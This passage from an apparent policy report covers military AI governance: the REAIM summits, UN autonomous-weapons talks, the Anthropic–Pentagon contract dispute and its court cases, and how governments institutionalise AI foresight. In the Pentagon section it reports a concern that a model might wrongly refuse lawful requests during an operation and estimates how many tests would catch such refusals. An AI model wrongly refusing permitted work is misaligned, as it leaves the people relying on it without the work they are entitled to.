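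Only 35 of 85 countries had signed up to the military AI principles when the REAIM summit in A Coruña closed, according to Particle News' *35 Nations Back Military AI Principles at REAIM Spain Summit*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45.

The REAIM texts became more practical as the largest military powers dropped out. The text from The Hague, REAIM (2023), mainly invited companies, academics and civil society to join the discussion. Critics told Reuters that it wasn't binding and ignored AI-guided drones. The Seoul text, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, added a call to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. DW reports that it also called for preventing AI from helping terrorists and others spread weapons of mass destruction.

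*Pathways to Action*, the A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026), asks states to test each system for a defined use, keep audit trails, appoint a national contact and consider arrangements for talking to rivals in a crisis. It also asks them to anticipate artificial general intelligence that outpaces the methods for checking it, but it doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

The American government changed between Seoul and A Coruña, and China had already stayed out of a less detailed text, so the detail may not be what drove the big powers away.

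REAIM has done more for sharing information than for contesting military uses of AI. None of the three texts rules out a particular kind of weapon. The summit in The Hague also had a "Responsible Innovation Hub" where companies could show their products, so the same firms both took part and exhibited. The A Coruña text's section on engagement with "industry, academia and civil society" mentions industry in all four paragraphs, academia in one, and civil society only in the heading.

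### The REAIM commission

The Dutch government also launched a Global Commission at the first summit. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. Its 17 other members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven and Michael Horowitz, who had worked on new military technology at the Pentagon. The commission had close to the mix of expertise this kind of dialogue needs, and its members had 18 months to work together, compared with two days at a summit.

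GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) makes recommendations to states, militaries and industry. Its central idea is that designers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, and into the institutions that will use it. A summary by HCSS, the Dutch research centre that served as the commission's secretariat, adds that the answers to questions about human control depend on the situation. A human check may cause a delay that is acceptable for a supply convoy but far too long for a ship under missile attack.

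The A Coruña text adopted the phrase "responsible by design" and took note of the report, which in diplomatic language does not mean agreeing with it. UNODA's *Responsible by Design* reports that one commissioner went further at a United Nations event in late 2025 and called for a binding rule on human control of nuclear weapons. States have not acted on this call.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

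The UN talks are narrower than REAIM and concern weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers, agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons. The Red Cross and campaign groups can attend and speak, but only states make decisions. They do so by consensus, so one government can block a text.

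On 21 November 2026, after 13 years, states agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). States have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

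The consensus rule keeps the major military powers involved, which REAIM no longer does, but it also lets them insist on weak terms. Campaigners against landmines faced the same trade-off in the 1990s. When the Convention's members wouldn't agree to a ban, Canada and other willing states negotiated one outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European states have left since Russia invaded Ukraine. Still, most countries gave up a weapon they had treated as ordinary. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same if the new talks stall, but they would lose the states with the most advanced drones.

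This is the best of the forums so far for contesting a use of AI, because a ban has been on the agenda from the beginning and campaigners can argue for it in front of governments. It's poorly suited to sharing technical information, because an engineer who knows why a targeting model fails has little reason to explain it to more than a hundred governments, some of them hostile.

### Mapping disagreement with a policy Delphi

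A policy Delphi uses the repeated questionnaires of the Delphi method, but its organisers want to learn where experts disagree and why, not steer them towards one answer. Ojanen and colleagues ran one on European AI governance in 2024 and published it in 2025. They invited 203 experts, and 29 took part: 22 in the first round, 19 in the second and 12 in both. Most came from universities, think tanks and EU institutions. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second. The panel had no military category, and the EU's AI Act exempts military uses, so the study matters here mainly for its method.

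In the first round, respondents rated statements twice, once for how likely they were and once for how desirable:

- Strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade: 86% thought it desirable, but only 28% thought it likely.
- AI developing too fast for governments over the next ten years: 81% thought it likely, and nobody thought it desirable.

The second round covered policy. Four in five panellists disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. 84% rated money and staff for enforcement as important for keeping the EU's rules up to date, but only 50% said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The panel had little faith in the UN as a forum and rated it well below standards bodies and other international agreements.

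Rating how likely a development is separately from how desirable it is could help military planners and ethicists understand each other. An officer who says that armed drones will soon choose their own targets may be predicting this or hoping for it, and an ethicist may mistake one for the other. Participants also don't know who the others are, so a junior engineer can disagree with a senior one.

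However, the scores can hide disagreement. Respondents rated AI's risks similarly, but their comments showed that some meant social harms in the next few years and others meant threats to human survival. The study also combines neighbouring answers when measuring consensus. It reports high consensus that severe limits on larger models were "neutral to unlikely", although 41% of respondents chose unlikely and 41% chose neutral. There were also only 22 respondents, and if one had answered differently on whether AI would outpace governments, the consensus would have dropped from "high" to "medium".

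To hear as many views as possible, Ojanen and colleagues let new people join for the second round and didn't show the panel its first-round answers in full. A traditional Delphi study would have asked the same experts to reconsider their answers after reading one another's reasons, so this one can't show whether an anonymous exchange changes anyone's mind.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The hardest test of such dialogue in 2026 began as a contract negotiation between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department gave the company top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it added an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Claude's terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance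 of Americans.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who has since taken charge of the government's early-warning system for AI companies. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits.

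Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Its formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March, under two laws.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed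 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

The government's case rests on who commands the military. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026), Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Unlike Amodei, a president is elected and can be voted out.

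The department also feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Michael took this as a warning, but Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may turn down the Pentagon's business but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a tool that a mission depends on.

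Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". The company couldn't enforce its two limits by technical means, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

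The two courts agreed on more than their results suggest, because they applied laws that define a supply chain risk differently. In Washington, the majority held that a company can pose a risk without a bad motive, because it shapes each new version of its model through training. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and did not cover an honest, open refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes both arguments.

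The courts disagreed most sharply over why the department acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She noted that officials kept pursuing a contract with the company after declaring it a danger, and that they conceded its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court's majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential.

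The fear about new versions is reasonable, but excluding one supplier does little to address it, because any developer's next model might refuse an order that the last one obeyed. The department could test each version before adopting it and keep using the old one until then, though tests can miss rare faults. If a model wrongly refuses one relevant request in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent tests will all miss the fault. With 3,000 tests, the chance falls to 5%.

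Neither court decided whether the armed forces should let AI kill without human approval or use it to watch Americans on a large scale. A contract is a bad way to settle those questions. If Amodei is right that the law is out of date, "all lawful uses" includes uses that legislators never considered, and Congress should consider them. Congress could also confirm that the law is adequate, if it is, with more authority than Hegseth has.

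The negotiation also suffered because its participants were bargaining in private while making their cases in public. In January Amodei privately explained Claude's weaknesses to Michael, and the same month he published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth issued his memorandum, people close to the talks briefed reporters, and both Amodei and Michael complained about the "noise". Amodei had every right to argue in public, but doing so made the private talks harder. Amodei and Michael's emails are now part of the court record, which may discourage the next company from being frank.

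### Obstacles and remedies

Classification keeps the people who understand a model from seeing what it does in the field. The government's version of Claude records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic has no access to them. A regular channel for questions about classified uses might have prevented what may have been a misunderstanding over the mission abroad.

Governments could give security clearance to a standing group of engineers and ethicists before they need its advice, since Anthropic's vetting took 18 months and models change a great deal in that time. However, a cleared ethicist who objects to a secret programme can't tell the public why. The group could partly address this by publishing how often it objected and how often officials accepted its advice, without the details.

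Competition is a bigger obstacle to candour than commercial secrecy, because officers need to know how a model fails more than how a company trained it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company that admits a weakness can lose a contract to one that keeps quiet. Officials could remove that advantage by making every bidder take the same tests and report the results. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) includes data from a tabletop exercise on what assurances buyers of military AI should seek, which could be a starting point.

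Fear of punishment is harder to remove. In her dissent, Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing. A department that wants to hear about problems could promise that a company that refuses a term will lose, at most, the contract.

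Companies that advise the military often also sell to it, as many of those at the US Army's April exercise did. The REAIM commission found a workable compromise, in which outside experts contributed papers but only the chair and commissioners were responsible for the conclusions. A defence ministry could take evidence from suppliers on the same terms.

Ethicists tend to join the dialogue last. In the Anthropic case, a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists gave its views on 16 March to an appeals court that by then had only a legal question to decide. This was 13 days after Hegseth's designation and months after the negotiations began.

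Ethicists can influence a military system more while officials are still writing its requirements, before anyone has signed a contract or trained a crew. They would need the right to a written answer, so that officials can't just ignore their advice. Even then, a ministry might cite its ethicist's involvement as proof that a weapon is acceptable. Some ethicists therefore need to work outside the ministry, without a clearance or contract, so that they are free to disagree.

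## Giving foresight a mandate, money and independence

Advisers also need to outlast the minister who appointed them. In 2018 Sweden set up a committee called Komet to help ministers make policy on new technology. It operated until the government changed in 2022, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators, a comparison of countries by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, so Sweden lost the committee just as ministers had more reason to consult it.

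A government has institutionalised foresight when the work no longer depends on one minister's interest. That takes three things:

- The work survives a change of government.
- Its findings reach decision-makers at a regular point, such as the annual budget.
- Someone has to answer the findings, even if only to reject them.

A country can give foresight a mandate, money or independence without giving it the other two. Estonia's parliament has had a foresight centre since 2017, and the centre is fairly secure because it has its own law. But Sustainable Governance Indicators describes its connection to the executive as only implicit. An adviser who sees the prime minister every morning is very well placed to influence decisions but may be gone after the election.

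### Five bodies against the three conditions

| Model | Example | Survives a change of government? | Regular route into decisions? | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit at the centre of government | Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Untested | Yes | No published duty |
| Central science office | UK Government Office for Science | Yes | Partly | No |
| Parliamentary committee | Finland's Committee for the Future | Yes | Yes, once per parliament | Yes |
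| Outside advisory board | US Defense Policy Board | The board did, but its members didn't | When the secretary asks | No |
| Technical institute | UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Partly | No |

Foresight specialists praise Singapore's centre most. It works for the prime minister's office, and Maharjan (2026), in a policy brief for the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, credits it with fitting its scenarios to the cabinet's priorities while keeping its analysis independent. However, the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has never had to win over a new government that campaigned against the old one. Its long life is therefore weak evidence that a similar centre would last in countries where power changes hands.

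The UK Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios under a Conservative government and rewrote them under Labour, so this work has survived a change of government. Its head, the chief scientific adviser, can take findings to the prime minister. But departments can ignore the scenarios without explaining why.

Finland comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Its parliament created the Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000, with 17 members from across the parties. Once in each parliamentary term, the government has to submit a report on what it expects in the future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee rarely handles bills or budgets, though, so even a thoughtful exchange may have no effect on policy.

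Sustainable Governance Indicators gives Finland 9 out of 10 for foresight. But it also reports that government planning remains rigid and tends to assume a single future, and that ministers cut a research programme directly linked to the cabinet's plans. Finland seems to have earned its score more for having the right bodies than for using them.

Outside boards are the easiest to dismiss. In April 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, dismissed the members of all the Pentagon's advisory bodies, saying he wanted "fresh thinking". Four months later the Pentagon re-established one of them, the Defense Policy Board, with up to 20 seats (Bertuca, 2025, *Defense Policy Board renewed*). A new secretary has good reason to want advisers he trusts, but members who know he can dismiss them all in one memo may hesitate to bring him bad news.

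An outside board can have much more protection than this. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, the government must respond in parliament to an independent committee's yearly progress report. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but only in public. A parliamentary majority can still remove such a legal duty, and the Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal the act.

Britain's AI Security Institute was less than a year old when the government changed in 2024. Labour kept it, renamed it and narrowed its work to security. The National Cyber Security Centre has acted quickly on the institute's results, although no rule required it to. The institute is also the best funded body of its kind. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) puts its total committed funding at over $330 million, compared with $39 million for Singapore's AI safety institute, $36 million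 for Canada's and $30 million for the American one.

### Ways to pay

A foresight unit can get its money in at least five ways:

| Source | Continuity | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent budget line | Good, until someone cuts it | Depends on who controls the line |
| Project money from departments | Poor, because projects end | Departments choose the questions |
| A share of each programme's budget | Rises and falls with the programmes | The unit gains when the programme it studies grows |
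| A duty in law | Good, but the duty brings no money by itself | Good, if ministers can't edit the report |
| Outside grants | Lasts as long as the grant | Free of ministers, but donors influence the topics |

Suppose a foresight unit pays all 12 of its staff from departmental projects, each with an 80% chance of renewal every year. After three years the unit can expect to have about six staff left, since 0.8^3 is roughly 0.5. If a permanent budget line pays for eight of the 12, the unit can expect to keep about ten. Those eight can also work on questions that no department wants to pay for, such as whether its own plan will fail.

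Some project money is still useful, because a department that pays for a study is more likely to read it. *Embedding Strategic Foresight into Strategic Planning and Management* (George, 2025) therefore recommends combining fixed funding with flexible funding for particular themes. Maharjan recommends the same and cites the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The GAO has a permanent foresight centre, while agencies pay for their own foresight from their planning budgets.

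From 1990 the US government set aside 3% of the Human Genome Project's budget, and later 5%, for research on the project's ethical, legal and social effects. If a government that spent $2 billion a year on AI programmes took the same approach, a 0.5% share would provide $10 million, as much as the American AI testing centre receives. The researchers wouldn't have to ask for money each year, but if they advised ministers to halve the programmes and ministers agreed, they would lose half their own funding.

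New Zealand's Public Service Act of 2020 required departments to produce a briefing on long-term trends, risks and opportunities at least once every three years, independently of ministers. This duty protects officials who have something unwelcome to write, but a cautious department could still satisfy the law with a well-researched briefing on a harmless subject.

Outside grants are common in AI policy, where donors worried about catastrophic risk paid for some of the published exercises, including RAND's. A grant can get work started years before a finance ministry would pay for it. But if a government unit depended on grants, critics could dismiss its warnings as the donors' opinions, and it would have to find new money or close when the donors stopped funding it.

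Even a unit with a mandate and a budget may struggle to hire. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing responsible use of AI, and by February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Pay is one likely difficulty. Mahmood reports that most American federal salaries are capped at $195,200, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns over $500,000.

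### What the guides recommend

The Government Office for Science commissioned one of the broader studies of how governments organise foresight. School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) covers eight countries, including Canada, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and sorts what helped them into four groups:

- Culture: foresight staff bring policymakers into the work early, so that the results are partly their own.
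- Processes: the unit produces a few regular set pieces, such as a survey of trends, that everyone can start from.
- Structures: a central unit works with people in the departments, and parliament, auditors and courts have a part.
- People: the government trains its own staff and has visible champions for the work.

Every country except the United States had a central foresight unit. No country had all the features. The study found few examples of foresight in parliaments and even fewer among auditors. Ministers would find it hardest to close a unit in those institutions, so they may be the most useful places to develop foresight.

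The OECD's *Building Anticipatory Capacity with Strategic Foresight in Government* assesses three governments that wanted to improve their foresight, those of Lithuania, Italy and Malta, as they stood in September 2024. Lithuania had gone further than the other two. It had written a national strategy for 2050 with the help of foresight, and its parliament had created its own Committee for the Future in December 2020. Parties hold seats on the committee in proportion to their size, and often send their leaders or deputy leaders.

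Continuity was still Lithuania's main problem. Researchers quoted by the OECD found that new governments were "not keen on implementing visions inherited from their predecessors", and that the country had no "hard mechanisms" to make them consider earlier work. The committee observed that reforms often don't survive a change of government and that parties quickly forget their long-term agreements, so a cross-party committee evidently isn't enough to ensure continuity. The OECD has recommended that ministers and parliament discuss foresight results systematically, which would at least make a new government say which plans it was dropping.

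George is concerned about the gap between foresight and planning. He quotes a senior official as saying, "Everybody loves strategic foresight, and everybody hates strategic planning." A day spent imagining the future is more fun than filling in a plan with targets. But he warns that if the day produces nothing a planner can use, foresight is often the first thing cut when budgets shrink. He makes 27 recommendations, drawn partly from foresight units in Flanders, Singapore, the European Commission and the GAO. Among other things, he advises governments to put foresight experts in their top strategy teams, keep foresight units small, and use foresight both when they write a plan and when they review it each year.

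Maharjan wants each government to appoint a central foresight lead who answers to the head of government or a cabinet-level authority, with a contact in every ministry. Foresight units typically have six to 15 professionals. He also wants officials to pick three to five investments for each scenario that would be worth having in several futures, and to put them into the budget. For Britain's five AI scenarios, that would produce a list of 15 to 25 items. Staff who can test a new model quickly would probably appear on it several times, and a finance ministry could fund the repeated items first.

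This advice is sensible, but the evidence behind it is weaker than the agreement suggests. Maharjan organises his brief under the same four headings as George, and his examples include George's four units, so the two are hardly independent. The School of International Futures chose countries already known for foresight. If researchers study only units still running, they can't tell whether the units that closed had the same features. The closures are therefore a better test of what protects a foresight body.

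### Three closures

The US Office of Technology Assessment had a stronger legal position than most foresight bodies. Its founding statute put it under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In its last years, the office cost a little over $20 million a year. Republicans won Congress in 1994, called the office wasteful and hostile to their interests, and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding, without needing to repeal the statute.

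The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had most of what George and Maharjan recommend. It was small, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and from 1973 its job was to give the defence secretary independent assessments of long-term military competition. On 13 March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to reassign the staff and cancel the contracts, according to a copy of the memo seen by Breaking Defense (2025). He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office. A commentary by the think tank CNAS (2025) urged him to reconsider, citing the office's history. Some critics of the office supported the order, including the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, who had complained for years about how it awarded contracts.

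The Pentagon has since restored the office with a smaller budget, but the episode still shows the weakness of depending on a single reader, the defense secretary. The office had served secretaries of both parties for half a century, and any of them could have closed it as Hegseth did. It also lost its contracts and its staff scattered, and their experience takes longer to restore than the office itself.

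The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on the long-term future published every four years. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the group in August 2025. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) describes this as part of a reorganisation that would cut her office from nearly 2,000 people to about 1,300.

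Money seems to have had little to do with this decision. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* explaining the cuts gives estimated savings for four other bodies, from $7 million to $40 million a year, but none for the Strategic Futures Group. The objection was to a draft of the 2025 report, which Gabbard's team concluded broke professional standards of analysis and pushed a partisan agenda at odds with all of the president's national security priorities.

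If the analysts broke professional standards, as charged, Gabbard had a reason to reject the draft, and reviewers from outside her office could have checked. The fact sheet gives no example. But a forecast that runs counter to a president's priorities can still be correct, and those are the forecasts a president would most want to see. Former officials told the *New York Times* that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Leon Fuerth had complained in 2009 that the council's studies changed no official's mind, but this draft did get officials' attention.

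The office continued to shrink in June 2026, when an acting director removed about 50 more staff in less than a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

All three closures came within about a year of a change in party control. Three cases are too few to show how often new governments close foresight bodies, but they suggest that the risk of closure is higher in the first year or so after such a change. A unit could prepare by finding supporters in the opposition before an election and having useful work ready for the new ministers in their first month.

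### The American AI testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the closest American equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. It began in the Commerce Department under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has kept it and renamed it twice, but its independence is now less certain.

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who held the job for only a few days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then. Also in April, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials, science policy head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three of the centre's senior officials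 would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross.

In November two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research on AI systems, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear whether anyone in the White House stopped publication. With no permanent leader and many departures, the centre might have struggled to publish anyway.

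Critics fear that officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could give the centre more prominence and more money. The centre receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and Mahmood counts 20 to 30 full-time staff. That comes to roughly $400,000 a person, which also has to cover the computing power for the centre's tests.

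Informal White House authority over the centre is a problem whichever side is right, because the Commerce Department and the White House can each say the other is in charge. If a law or a published order gave the White House that authority, Congress could ask Kratsios why a report hadn't appeared.

### Closeness and independence

A foresight unit has to be close enough to ministers that they listen, but independent enough to tell them what they don't want to hear. More of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose a unit in the prime minister's office gets 80% of its reports read, but tones down half of its unwelcome findings to stay on good terms. Then 40% of those findings reach the prime minister intact. If a unit in a distant agency tones down only 10% but gets only 30% of its reports read, 27% get through.

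The close unit does better here, even though it is much less frank. It loses its advantage only if it tones down more than about two-thirds of its unwelcome findings. That supports the people who want CAISSI nearer the president. But neither outsiders nor the prime minister can see how much a unit tones down, so a minister who has heard no bad news for a year can't tell whether there was any.

Publication helps with this, because outsiders can compare what the unit wrote with what happened. A government could make publication the default, for instance by releasing every evaluation after 60 days unless the director records a security reason for holding it back. Some findings need to stay secret for longer, as the weaknesses in widely used encryption did, but legislators could see how many reports the director had held back, even if they couldn't read them all.

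A government can also have two foresight bodies. One works inside the government and helps ministers, accepting some loss of frankness. The other works for parliament or the auditors and is free to contradict the government. In the United States, the GAO's foresight centre has this kind of independence because the GAO belongs to Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. For AI, the second body would need access to unreleased models, but companies may be reluctant to give access to both bodies. The inside body could instead share its test results under the same security rules.

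### The case for a law

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded in 2021, wants Congress to establish AI foresight in law. Mahmood argues for this by pointing out that AI's growing demand for electricity was predictable by 2022, and that a small office following the trends could have warned the government years earlier. No such office existed, because no one had the staff or the mandate. The bodies that could do this now, CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, are not established by statute, so a later administration could close them or give them different work. That uncertainty probably also makes it harder for them to hire.

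He proposes that Congress authorise both bodies and give CAISSI between $50 million and $100 million a year. AI companies would voluntarily send CAISSI confidential reports, and CAISSI would send a quarterly report with a classified annex to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and the leaders of congressional committees. If members of Congress receive the same report as the White House, an official who wants to bury a finding has to hide it from both.

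The electricity example is less convincing than it looks, because the right trend is easy to pick in hindsight. An office in 2022 would have followed dozens of trends, and some would not have continued. Mahmood himself gives the research group Epoch AI, which isn't part of any government, as a model for the analysis. The better reason for a public body is that it can see classified intelligence and has regular access to decision-makers.

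Mahmood is mainly worried about future administrations. He wants the law to bar CAISSI from work on diversity, equity and inclusion, which he says the Biden administration tried to impose on it. Democrats may see that clause as partisan, which could leave CAISSI in the position of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1994, when one party regarded it as belonging to the other. The worries about CAISSI in late 2026 also concern the current administration, so a law that protected the centre only from the next president wouldn't address them.

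In June the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The authorisation would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. It provided up to $10 million for 2026.

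The unanimous vote may protect the centre more than the amount of money does, since both parties will find it harder to attack a body they voted for. Legislators could protect the centre further at almost no cost by giving the director a fixed term, making publication the default, and requiring the commerce secretary to answer each evaluation in writing. A president could still appoint a weak director, and Congress could still refuse the money, but they would have to do so openly. An informal request from the White House would no longer be enough to change who the centre's staff answer to.

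## Whether foresight changes policy

A law can keep a foresight body open, but ministers can still ignore its work. Suppose a British minister plans to ban companies from releasing frontier AI until AISI has tested it, and then spends a day working through scenarios. The day could have three kinds of effect:

- Decision effect: the minister does something different, such as dropping the ban and hiring more testers.
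- Learning effect: the minister keeps the ban but now understands that it can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model, and starts asking officials about that.
- Justification effect: the minister had already settled on the ban, and quotes a scenario in parliament to defend it.

Researchers who study how governments use evidence call these instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. *Developing the capacity to assess the impact of foresight* (Johnston, 2012) gives a looser list of effects, sorting the impacts of major projects into four groups: raising awareness, informing policy, helping people deal with uncertainty, and influencing policy, investment or public attitudes. Only the last group includes a changed decision, so a foresight unit can truthfully report an impact when it has only raised awareness of a subject.

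A stress test can be worth running even if the policy passes and stays the same, as long as the test had a fair chance of finding a fault. Foresight can also change policy for the worse, as it probably would if an official read a scenario about a race with China and cut safety testing to go faster.

### Why a changed decision is hard to show

To show that foresight changed a decision, one has to know what the government would have done without it, and that can't be observed. Comparing countries helps only a little, because governments that pay for foresight are often already richer and better organised.

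Delay makes the influence of foresight on policy harder to trace. A scenario written in 2026 might influence a law in 2031, through a junior official who attended the workshop and later ran a department. By then the official will have read hundreds of other papers and may not remember where the idea came from.

Successful foresight can also be hard to recognise, because an attack that was prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a severe AI-enabled cyberattack each year, and a foresight exercise leads it to buy defences that either halve the risk or do nothing. The chance of five years without an attack is 77% (0.95^5) if the defences work and 59% (0.9^5) if they don't. After five years without an attack, an official who began with even odds that the defences work should be only 57% sure that they do.

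Foresight practitioners admit that their effect on policy is hard to show. At a conference described by the University of Southampton, someone asked the speaker Stephen Boucher why foresight wasn't part of policymaking after 30 years. He replied, "Showing impact is, well, it is hard." Gardner, Barela and Bontoux (2024) point out in *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight* that evaluators of advocacy campaigns face much the same problem and have spent 20 years developing methods for it.

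### What the reviews found

In *Impact of technology foresight*, Cassingena Harper (2013) reviewed national foresight programmes in 13 countries for the British innovation foundation Nesta. She gave priority to evaluated programmes, though the evaluations ranged from international panels to self-reviews. She divided effects into immediate ones, such as new contacts between universities and companies, intermediate ones, such as a new research programme, and ultimate ones, such as a more innovative economy. No evaluation had conclusively demonstrated an ultimate effect.

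In some of her examples, foresight changed decisions. Luxembourg used its exercise to choose what its research programmes would fund. South Korea has required regular technology foresight by law since 2001, and 90 of the 200 technologies studied in its 2008 exercise became national priorities. Even there, continued investment in foresight was in question because the government wanted more tangible results.

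Foresight can influence research funding relatively easily, because the ministry that commissions it often controls the money too. By contrast, a health ministry, a finance ministry and several hundred hospital managers have to accept a warning about AI and hospitals before it changes policy.

Hungary's foresight programme, which ran from 1997 to 2000, had a less direct effect. A change of government and the lack of a champion delayed its recommendations. But an international panel later concluded that its ideas had reached policy anyway, through the participants' contacts or "simply by having cogent text available when policies were being drafted". If this is common, evaluators who check only whether ministers accepted recommendations will miss much of foresight's influence.

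*Success factors for achieving policy impact in foresight studies* (Cox, Swift and Rhisiart, 2015) draws on a literature review and 15 telephone interviews conducted for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. It found stronger effects on how governments make policy than on what the policies achieve. Participants formed networks and learned to plan further ahead, but politics often determined the final choice. The interviewees research, communicate or commission foresight, so they had reasons to think it useful. The study lists 17 success factors, such as involving a policy customer from the start, but 15 interviews can't show which matter most.

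*Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, an OECD paper by Monteiro and Dal Borgo, uses the term "impact gap" for the distance between foresight expertise and its use in pursuing policy goals. The causes they list include short-term thinking, a shortage of skills, and results that arrive too late for decision-makers. They present their remedies as hypotheses for others to test.

Governments mostly use foresight to choose priorities or draft policies, and seldom to evaluate them. In *Rethinking Evidence Use*, Taffoni (2026) describes foresight as appearing in background reports and one-off exercises, unconnected to evaluation. This makes it less useful and harder to assess. For example, if nobody revisits the assumptions behind a 2026 AI law in 2030, governments won't learn whether the scenarios used to draft it improved the law.

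In a May 2026 article in *Policy and Society*, Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni ask whether officials should treat foresight as evidence. According to ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), they argue that officials trust randomised trials and statistics more than scenarios, partly because foresight has no agreed quality standards. They propose three conditions for foresight to count as evidence: robust methods that others can challenge, a design that suits the setting, and a fair mix of participants.

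De Vito and Taffoni examine an EU horizon-scanning programme and a set of British scenarios for reaching net zero emissions. Morrison, who promotes his own planning method on his blog, reads the two cases as good work with too little follow-up. The three conditions are a conceptual framework, so researchers still need to test whether policymakers use foresight more when it meets them. An official could consider a scenario excellent evidence but have no budget to act on it.

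### What the experiments measured

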